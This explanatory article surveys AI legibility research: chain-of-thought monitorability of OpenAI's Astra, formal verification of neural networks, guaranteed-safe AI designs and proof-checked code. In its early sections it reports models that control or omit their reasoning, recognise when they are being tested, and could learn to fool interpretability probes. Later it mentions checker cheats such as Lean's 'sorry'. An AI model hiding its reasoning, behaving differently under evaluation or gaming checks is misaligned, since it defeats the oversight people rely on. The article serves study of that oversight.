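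Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of similar length, but it remained on two tests. In one of them, "Patient Opinion", the added information shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that information. Astra's actions, however, were more informative to the monitor than Sol's.

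The UK's AI Security Institute found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve problems that take people 3.6 minutes. This weakens the best argument for relying on chains of thought, because fewer tasks now require the model to write its reasoning down.

Astra is also much better at controlling what its chain of thought looks like. OpenAI had treated the lack of this ability as good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of the reasoning, and quite confident that the architecture is not the cause. If so, developers can avoid both of these known dangers and still lose legibility.

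OpenAI released Astra because it behaved better than Sol in alignment tests. But Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that at the highest reasoning effort Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence either way. Apollo could discover this problem only because it could still read some of Astra's reasoning. OpenAI concludes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that developers also need ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

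### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI's policy is to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Developers have struggled to do this consistently. The safety research organisation Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* that a technical error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI later found that graders had received the reasoning in some of its own training runs, including GPT-5.4 Thinking's, where 1.5 per cent of attempts were affected.

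OpenAI checked for damage and found that giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and that monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this, but describes a case the checks could miss. Suppose the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. They would make up 15 in every million attempts overall, too few to move an average, but with enough training the model might still learn to stop mentioning it. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3 per cent. He was at least as concerned that training on the answers could also change the reasoning, and that new models learn from the text of older ones.

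Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8 per cent of all inputs contain reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one of these is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9 per cent. For an error that affects 1 in 10,000 episodes, the chance is only about 1 per cent. A more sensitive test is to change only the reasoning and see whether the reward changes, which software can do for many episodes.

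### Using internal signals to steer training

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay from Goodfire, describes a plan to use interpretability to choose what a model learns from each example, which the company calls intentional design. Goodfire wants to use a model's internal signals to guide its training, whereas OpenAI tries to avoid using written signals that way.

Goodfire's simplest illustration is a text that does basic arithmetic in the style of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire separates these lessons using the features of a sparse autoencoder. Software measures how far the gradient points in each feature's direction at each token, then multiplies this by the feature's activation. The average over the text indicates how much training on the example would affect that feature.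 The resulting list contained the expected lessons, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

A developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate style. Goodfire imagines that a language model with a written set of principles would eventually make this choice for every example.

Deleting the unwanted part of the gradient doesn't work. Suppose two units, u and v, both produce pirate speech, both start at 0, and the training loss is lowest when u + v = 1. Gradient descent raises each to 0.5. If the software blocks every change to u, then v rises to 1. The model still talks like a pirate, but someone who watches only u, the unit labeled "pirate", sees no change. Goodfire agrees that this approach fails, and says that other algorithms can select lessons without working against gradient descent.

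Critics object that any such use of interpretability will make the tools unreliable. Dario Amodei has proposed keeping interpretability as a test set, used to check a model but never to train it. If training also uses the tools, a clean reading may only show that the model has learned to produce clean readings. This happens when developers train directly against a probe. Gradient descent then computes which small changes in the activations would lower the reading, and shifting a few activations is usually easier than removing a complicated behaviour.

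Goodfire replies that the outcome depends on the method. To reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), its researchers rewarded a model using the readings of a probe that ran on a frozen copy of the model. The copy processes the text that the model in training writes, so that model can raise its reward only by changing its text, not by rearranging its own activations. According to Goodfire, hallucinations fell, the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself.

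That last result is the most important because it tests whether the reading kept its meaning. But it is the company's own summary, without error rates, and hallucinations may be an easy case. A model can often avoid them honestly by admitting that it doesn't know, so it may gain much less from hiding them than from hiding a successful cheat. The model could also still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy fails to recognise.

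Keeping interpretability for testing doesn't remove the pressure entirely either. Suppose that of every 100 models a company might train, 60 are good, 30 have a fault that the test detects, and 10 have a fault that it misses. If the company discards every model that fails and trains another until one passes, it ends up with a bad model in 10 of 70 cases, or 14 per cent. If it instead uses the same tool in training, this repairs some of the 30 detectable faults and hides the rest. The company is then less likely to end up with a bad model as long as training hides fewer than one in seven of those faults. If training hides all 30, 40 per cent of the models will be bad and none will fail the test. The dispute is therefore partly about the share of detectable faults that training hides, which researchers could measure for each method and each kind of fault.

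Goodfire also suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little compute, because they run constantly, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. If two tools each miss 10 per cent of faults independently, both miss only 1 per cent. But if they rely on the same assumption about how models represent information, they may miss the same 10 per cent. Goodfire acknowledges this limit and hopes that more flexible tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model, will share fewer assumptions with those used in training.

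### Following a model from one checkpoint to the next

Even if nobody trains against a readable signal, its meaning can drift. Goodfire considers this perhaps the most difficult technical problem for its plan. In the network that computes 3a + b, the unit that holds a could gradually change to hold a + b. If its output weight stays at 3 and the other unit's weight changes from 1 to −2, the output is 3(a + b) − 2b, which is still 3a + b. The label "a" would now be false, but no test of outputs would reveal the change. To detect it, someone has to change b alone and see whether the unit responds.

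Developers can repeat such tests throughout training if they save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at a given moment. A person who wants to follow the model's development needs other records as well:

| Record | What a person can find out from it |
|---|---|
| The training examples, in order, including the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning | What the model learned from between two checkpoints |
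| The reward for each attempt, and everything the grader received | Whether a readable signal affected the reward |
| The state of the training software at each checkpoint | What happens if training restarts with one thing changed |
| The readings of every probe and feature on a fixed set of inputs | Whether the labels still fit |
| The earlier models whose text went into the training data | Which habits the model could have inherited |

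With 1,000 checkpoints, developers can find out when a property appeared in about ten tests, provided that it appeared once and stayed. They test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. This narrows the change to a thousandth of the training. To find its cause, they can restart from the checkpoint just before it and leave out the examples they suspect. If the property no longer appears, they have much better evidence than they could get from Steerling's search for similar training texts.

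Repeating part of a large model's training is expensive. After the accidental grading, OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same monitorability score, but it didn't for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Outsiders can't repeat the training at all. Redwood Research's reviewer noted that even the amount of reinforcement learning, which matters a great deal in judging the risk, is commercially sensitive.

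Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint. Korbak and colleagues suggest doing this if monitorability falls during training, although the model then loses whatever it has learned since. Because Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, an earlier version would probably have been easier to monitor but less capable. OpenAI released the finished model and extended its monitoring of reasoning and actions to outside users whenever Astra uses tools.

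## Proving properties of a neural network

Tests, probes and monitors examine only the inputs they are given. A proof about a neural network covers every input in a stated set, including those that nobody has tried. It has the form

for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) meets the specification S,

where a specification is a precisely stated requirement, such as "the output is at most 1". Formal verification means proving statements of this kind.

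Passing many tests only limits how high a network's failure rate plausibly is. A proof shows that the rate is zero for inputs in X, but it doesn't cover inputs outside X. If the statement is false, anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once.

### A bound on a small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. Its hidden units compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), and its output is their sum. How large can the output get?

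The simplest method tracks the range of each unit. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second's. Their sum is therefore at most 2. This proof is valid, but the bound is loose, because the output could reach 2 only if a and b were each larger than the other, which is impossible.

Someone who notices that the two units can't both be positive can prove a tighter bound. Only one of them contributes at a time, and it contributes at most 1, so the output is at most 1. This upper bound can't be reduced further, because the output is exactly 1 when a = 1 and b = 0.

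A computer can find the same bound without this insight by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero, so two units have four combinations. Within each combination the network is a linear formula, so its maximum is easy to compute. The largest of these maxima is 1. But n units have 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

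### Why no method is always fast

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, show that this growth is more than a flaw of one method. They translate logic puzzles into networks, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a condition such as "p or q or not r", a unit can help to compute

1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − (1 − r)).

This is 0 if p and q are false and r is true, and 1 in every other case. The results for n conditions add up to n only if all of them hold, and a few extra units can restrict the inputs to 0 or 1. The network's output can therefore reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

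Puzzles of this kind are NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time on the hardest ones, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The same therefore applies to deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample.

Many real problems are much easier than the worst case. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one by one, and considers a unit's two cases separately only when repairs keep failing. They tried it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

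The networks receive the distance between two aircraft, along with their directions and speeds, and recommend a turn or report "clear of conflict". According to one specification, a network must not report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching, and both aircraft are flying faster than stated speeds. A proof covers every combination of values in these ranges, which no finite number of test flights could do.

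### Straight lines and branching

The best tools now use a method called bound propagation and split into cases only where it falls short. They don't give each unit a fixed range. They limit it by straight lines that depend on the inputs. In the example, a − b lies between −1 and 1, and on that interval

max(0, a − b) ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 and max(0, b − a) ≤ (b − a + 1)/2.

When the software adds the two right-hand sides, a and b cancel and leave 1. The lines preserve the connection between the units, which the ranges did not, so the software finds the best bound without splitting the problem into cases.

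The proof gets harder if we add two units, max(0, a − b − 0.5) and max(0, b − a − 0.5), each with an output weight of −2. The output now rises until a and b are 0.5 apart and then falls, so its true maximum is 0.5, but we still can't prove a bound below 1 using straight lines alone.

The software then branches, which means that it considers a ≥ b and a < b separately. If a ≥ b, the first unit's output is exactly a − b, and the second and fourth units are off. The third may be on or off, but a ReLU's output is never less than half its input. The network's output is therefore at most

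(a − b) − 2 × (a − b − 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

The other case works the same way, so two cases are enough, even though the four units have 16 combinations. In a larger network, the software keeps splitting any case whose bound is still too high. Better lines reduce the number of cases, but it can still grow exponentially.

### What current tools can verify

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen tools did on thousands of such problems. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a great deal with the kind of problem:

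| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Requirement | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advice in stated situations | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | The same class for all points near a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image generator with a checker | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The picture shows a car at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
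| Image classifier (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label | 160 of 200 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but only five of their inputs vary. One network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of the problems about it involved changing only a single pixel. The success rates also depend on how people chose the problems. For CIFAR-100, they removed problems that a basic method could already solve.

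In 2017, the ACAS Xu problems took between seconds and days to solve, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The networks violated the requirement in 47 of them.

Most of the problems in the competition concerned robustness, meaning that small changes to the input don't change the result. A proof of robustness doesn't show that the result is right. If a classifier labels a picture of a cat as a truck, a proof may show that it makes the same mistake on every slightly different version of that picture. Other problems required predictions to stay within a stated error, a larger input to lead to a larger output, or a controller to keep a drone stable.

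The transformers in the competition were far smaller than modern language models. Two of them, both image classifiers, had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their developers had simplified the design to make verification easier. Steerling, the language model with named concepts, has about 100,000 times as many parameters.

The sentence classifier shows how people can partly get around this limit. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units decides, for example, whether the sentence asks if the user is talking to a robot. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained their numbers. The tools then tried to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. They succeeded for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample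 may not match any real sentence, and rewordings that the researchers didn't generate may lie outside the box. The proofs also don't check the language model that produces the numbers.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition correctly labels 83.5 per cent of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a simpler set of photographs. For 66.0 per cent of the pictures, a tool could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range alters the label. When developers trained the same design for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

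### Trusting the prover

Verification tools are programs and can have faults too. Eight of the thirteen tools lost points for wrong answers or for missing or invalid counterexamples. One had 955 such penalties, partly because of a last-minute bug. Another, SobolBox, searches for violations and may report that a requirement holds if it finds none, which is careful testing rather than proof. It gave the right answer on all 60 problems about a controller for taxiing aircraft but got two wrong on the image generators.

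The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties, which is good evidence that it works. But its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so people who want to rely on its proofs still have to trust a large program that a language model mostly wrote.

A better solution than reading the whole tool would be to have it write out each proof in full. A much simpler program could then check every step, and nobody would need to trust the tool that found the proof. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. At present, tools in the competition have to provide evidence only when they claim that a requirement is false.

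Most tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If a proof shows that one label's score is always at least 0.0000001 higher than another's, rounding on a real chip could still reverse their order. Some tools account for rounding, but their proofs apply only to a particular way of doing the arithmetic.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In the network with two inputs, noticing that the two units can't both be positive removed the need to check the cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding also shortens proofs about trained transformers. They trained 151 models from different random starts, each with one attention head and no neuron layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92 per cent of the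 16.8 million possible inputs.

The researchers first worked out how one model does this, then confirmed the explanation on the others. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to into the output. For the inputs 7, 12, 31 and 30, about 77 per cent of the attention goes to 31 and nearly all the rest to 30, so the model answers 31.

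They then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each is a calculation that takes a model's weights and returns an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the calculation assumes the worst. These are the average results for some of them:

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
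| Treat attention, copying and the direct path from input to output separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but without a trick for adding related terms | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because the head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of distractors is no worse than the worst of them. Roughly speaking, if the model finds 31 when the only distractor is 7 and when the only distractor is 12, it must find 31 when both are present.

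The trick in the third strategy addresses the same problem that made the bound of 2 loose. Suppose a calculation adds y and −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the minimum of each term gives 0 − 10 = −10. Gross and colleagues move most of the shared part from one term to the other before they take any minimums. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy is half as high.

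They measured understanding by the number of values that a proof has to treat as unknown. This number fell from about a billion for the first strategy to about 8,000 for the third, and proofs that left less unexplained were generally shorter. The quality of the explanation mattered too. Some strategies assume that a single pattern, the size of the numbers, controls attention. When this assumption was more accurate for a particular model, the guarantee was usually higher, without the proof being any longer.

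The guaranteed accuracy is still much lower than the models' actual accuracy. The third strategy leaves about 5 million inputs without a guarantee, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong.

### Small errors that could add up

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. To shorten the proofs further, they replaced several of the model's weight matrices with simpler ones, and each replacement caused a small error. The combined error was small in practice, but the proof had to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. This made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude too large, so the guaranteed accuracy became worthless.

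Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors of 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative. Their sum is typically about 1, but it could be 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for the cancellation. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for arguments about the typical case, which would give up the certainty that distinguishes a proof from a test.

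Later work has tried to generalize the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source, since an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to find circuits automatically, with provable guarantees.

People still had to write each proof strategy by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how software could in principle build the proof from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with one set of features. The proof compares the model's activations with the crosscoder's version of them, one layer at a time:

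error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from this layer,

where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 590, even before counting any new errors. For a small model that writes simple stories, the bounds were meaningful within a single neuron layer but worthless for the whole model.

Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders to reduce this overlap. The strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30 to 60 per cent, and the crosscoders copied activations almost as accurately as before. In one layer, a crosscoder trained this way kept 63 per cent of its performance when only the strongest feature at each neuron remained, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary one. This makes a proof easier, but it is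 still far from a guarantee for the complete model.

### Proof without understanding, and understanding without proof

Running the transformer on all 16.8 million inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, but the results don't show that it uses attention to compare numbers. A proof about ACAS Xu can also have far too many cases for a person to follow. Katz and colleagues turned to software because they consider large networks incomprehensible to people. As with the capped drug pump, people can be certain that a requirement holds without understanding the network.

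People can also understand how a network works without being able to turn that understanding into a short proof with a strong guarantee. Gross and colleagues can explain in two sentences how their transformer finds the largest number, and their experiments support the explanation. Yet their short proofs guarantee far less than the model achieves, because the explanation leaves out thousands of small effects that don't seem to matter.

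Proving a property of a network and understanding the network also protect against different dangers. Suppose the hospital's network behaves well except in one rare combination of circumstances. If the staff can state exactly what it must never recommend, a proof would rule that out for every combination, including the rare one. But they have to think of the requirement first, and harm to a patient is much harder to specify than a distance between aircraft. Someone who could read the network might discover a danger that nobody had thought of.

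A proof based on an explanation can also help a developer notice when further training has made the explanation false. Gross and colleagues' strategies return a valid bound on accuracy for any weights in a model of the same design, including weights for which the explanation is wrong. If further training led the model to find the largest number in a different way, the guaranteed accuracy would probably fall even if the real accuracy stayed the same, and the developer would know to re-examine how the model works.

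## Designing a whole system around a proof

A proof about a neural network can show that its outputs stay within limits, but people usually care about the effects of those outputs. Even if we prove that the drug pump from the first section never requests a dose above 10, a jammed valve could still give the patient more. A proof about the dose the patient receives has to include a mathematical description of the valve, the sensors and everything else between the network and the vein.

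Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building whole systems around such proofs. Their co-authors include Russell, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Clark Barrett, who helped to develop Reluplex. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee made from three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its environment, including what its designers are unsure about.
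- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that anyone can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how developers built the AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues say it holds even if nobody can interpret the AI. But people must be able to read the world model and the specification, because a mistake in either can make a valid proof useless.

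This could make legibility much easier to achieve. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it's an empirical question in any given field whether readable world models are easier to build than readable decision-makers.

### A pump with an imperfect sensor

Suppose an infusion pump gives a patient a painkiller. An opaque network chooses the rate, a sensor measures how much of the drug has left the pump, and a few lines of ordinary code can close the valve. The three parts could look like this:

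| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| World model | The sensor's reading is within 5 per cent of the true amount, and closing the valve stops the flow at once |
| Specification | The patient receives at most 10 milligrams in an hour |
| Verifier | A program that checks a proof that the ordinary code enforces this limit |

The code closes the valve when the reading for the hour reaches 9.5 milligrams. The reading is at least 95 per cent of the true amount, so the true amount is at most 9.5 / 0.95 = 10 milligrams. This limit holds whatever rate the network chooses, so the hospital can retrain or replace the network without a new proof.

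An engineer who reads the world model may object that real valves take time to close. If this valve takes two seconds to close and the pump delivers up to 0.01 milligrams a second, another 0.02 milligrams can get through. Lowering the threshold to 9.48 solves the problem, since 9.48 / 0.95 + 0.02 is just under 10. The engineer can find this mistake by reading one line of a table, without looking at the network.

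Suppose the sensor breaks and keeps showing 4 milligrams. The valve never closes, and at full speed the patient receives 36 milligrams in an hour. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this sensor because it covers only sensors that err by at most 5 per cent.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include this kind of doubt. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If the sensor fails in at most one hour in 100,000, a pump that runs for a year has a guarantee of

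0.99999^8760 ≈ 92 per cent.

A hospital with hundreds of pumps would find that unacceptable, even though the proof contains no errors.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want software to monitor the system during use for signs that the world model is wrong. The pump could compare its sensor's reading with the number of turns its motor has made. If the two don't match, a simpler backup controller takes over. Switching the pump off might be dangerous for a patient who depends on the drug, so the backup could deliver it at a low, fixed rate. Engineers would need a separate proof that this is safe.

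### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Low | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: an opaque simulator trained on data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models that provably agree with the laws of physics |
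| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 5: rules written by AI, with every part audited by people | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure |

They consider a verifier strong enough only at level 8 or above. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read, but they say level 9 is sufficient for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof of any length.

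Level 5 for world models means having none, so the specification has to hold in every possible world. "Never request a dose above 10" is such a specification, which is why it was so easy to prove and guarantees so little about the patient.

People can't always read a part that has a high level. A level 4 specification is a logical formula in which opaque networks define some of the concepts. For example, the formula might forbid injuring a person, while a network defines what counts as a person. Someone could understand every symbol and still not know what the system is allowed to do, because the opacity would have moved from the AI into its specification.

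### Theories with probabilities

Nobody can write an accurate world model by hand for something as complicated as human physiology. One could train a model on data instead, but many machine learning methods give wrong answers with high confidence in new situations. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an alternative that Bengio favours, in which a neural network estimates the probability of different theories given the data. Each theory can be an explicit model of causes and effects that a person can inspect.

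Bengio has since developed this idea into a proposal called Scientist AI. The system would suggest explanations for what it observes and use them to answer questions with stated probabilities, but would have no goals of its own. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm.

Suppose another AI proposes giving a patient two drugs together, and the hospital's limit for the risk of serious harm is 1 per cent. The system considers three theories of how the drugs interact:

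| Theory | Probability of the theory | Risk of harm if it is true | Contribution to the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drugs do not interact | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| One drug slows the breakdown of the other | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Together they stop the heart | 1% | 90% | 0.90% |

The total is 1.44 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the proposal. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would have put the risk at 0.1 per cent and approved it. A doctor can also see that most of the risk comes from the least probable theory and order a heart test to settle the question.

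This explanation is much more useful than a bare refusal, but only if the table includes the right theories. Software can't list every possible theory, so it draws a sample. With 100 draws, the theory about the heart has a 37 per cent chance of never coming up, in which case the estimated risk falls to roughly 0.5 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the estimates to approach the correct ones as developers use larger networks and more training. Until then, people have to trust the network that assigns the probabilities, which is as opaque as any other.

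### From a trained network to ordinary code

The plan so far leaves the opaque network in place and builds a checked system around it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes replacing the network. Developers would train a network to discover how to do a task, use AI to extract what it has learned and write that as ordinary code, then prove that the code meets a specification. AI could write the code and the proof, but people would control the specification, and AI would not write the program that checks the proof. One such checker, for a large library of formal mathematics called Metamath, is 300 lines long.

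Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are special because of how well they learn. Once a network has found a good method, traditional software should be able to carry it out just as efficiently. If so, making a system legible would not reduce its capability. But this assumes the method fits into a reasonable amount of code. If a language model's ability depends on billions of small facts and exceptions, the extracted program might be as large as the model and no easier to verify.

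They also argue that only proof is enough, because a safety property that has no proof must have some way of failing, and a very capable AI may find it. But a proof can exist without anyone having found it, since the only proof may require checking more cases than any computer could handle. So the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system has a flaw.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried the extraction step with a program called MIPS. They used recurrent neural networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS works as follows:

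1. It searches for the smallest network that gets every test case right.
2. It simplifies the weights by looking for a tidier version of the network with the same outputs.
3. It looks for whole numbers in the hidden state. If the state only takes values like 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so these values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It searches for the simplest formulas that produce the same results and writes them in Python.

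The second step, simplification, matters a great deal. In a task to add up the last five numbers in a list, the unsimplified program is full of constants such as 483 and −187, while the simplified one stores the last five numbers and adds them.

The best example is a network that adds binary numbers. Its hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two binary digits: the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. The extracted code adds two digits and the carry at each step, as in school arithmetic. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), it starts from the right, where 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1. Next, 1 + 0 plus the carry gives 0 and carries 1. The last carry becomes the leading digit, which makes 100, or 4.

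The researchers then proved by hand, using the verification language Dafny, that the code adds binary numbers correctly in every case, including those outside the test set. They didn't have to show that the code was a faithful copy of the network, because the proven code could replace it. This avoids the main difficulty with explaining finished models, but only for tasks with a complete specification. Nobody can write down exactly what counts as a good answer to a letter of complaint, so people would have to judge code extracted for that task by comparing it with the network.

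MIPS extracted correct code for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, working only from examples, solved 30, but it failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in the other 30 tasks the network had learned the task but MIPS failed to extract the code. One of these tasks was finding the largest number so far in a list. In several tasks about finding the most common number, the networks had used continuous quantities, which MIPS can't convert into whole numbers. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls the addition program a toy example.

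Later work extracts programs from transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers simple programs from transformers that each learned one artificial task and still worked on inputs longer than those in training. This reverses Tracr, which turns RASP programs into transformers. It is still unknown whether language models contain such programs. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer for extraction. It does about as well as MIPS on the tasks they share and can also handle continuous quantities.

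Readable code can reveal mistakes that a score hides. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) gives the example of a program that correctly counts seven occurrences of an item but can't answer "seven" because that isn't among its possible answers. The study also found that accuracy can fall as training gradually turns the model's soft choices into the yes-or-no choices that code requires.

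### Software that AI writes and proves

For ordinary software, developers can skip the trained network and have a language model write the code. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested whether language models can also supply the proof. They call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a person describes a program in ordinary language and accepts code that may have bugs.

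One of their tasks is again to add binary numbers. The specification says that if both inputs contain only zeros and ones, the output must too, and its value must be the sum of their values. The language model has to write a function and a proof. A proof checker then accepts the result or returns error messages, and the model usually gets five attempts. The results differed widely between three verification languages:

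| Language | Tasks after quality checks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,166 | 44% |
| Lean | 6,368 | 27% |

Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, whereas Lean needs more guidance. But the tasks also differed. Nearly two-thirds of the Lean tasks came from a collection that includes problems where several functions have to work together.

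These figures are a year old and probably too low for current models. On an older, easier test that supplies the Dafny code and requires only the proof, the best result rose from 68 to 96 per cent in the year before the study. Progress in writing code has been at least as fast. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own in 2026, a job that would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Verification has not kept up, and most tasks in the vericoding benchmark require only a single function.

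The benchmark also shows why people still have to read specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample and found a handful with trivial solutions. For example, a specification for sorting might require only that the output be in order, and a program that always returns an empty list would provably satisfy it. The researchers also had to block ways of cheating, such as the Lean command "sorry", which tells the checker to accept a claim without proof. Software can search for that command, but missing requirements are much harder to detect automatically.

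### How ARIA's programme changed direction

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. Dalrymple started the programme, which has run since mid-2024. The original plan was to show that AI can do valuable work, such as balancing an energy grid, behind a "gatekeeper" that allows only actions that meet a specification. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

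The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why, shortly before applications closed, he stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to mathematical tools instead.

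ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from an AI that people can run without it. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

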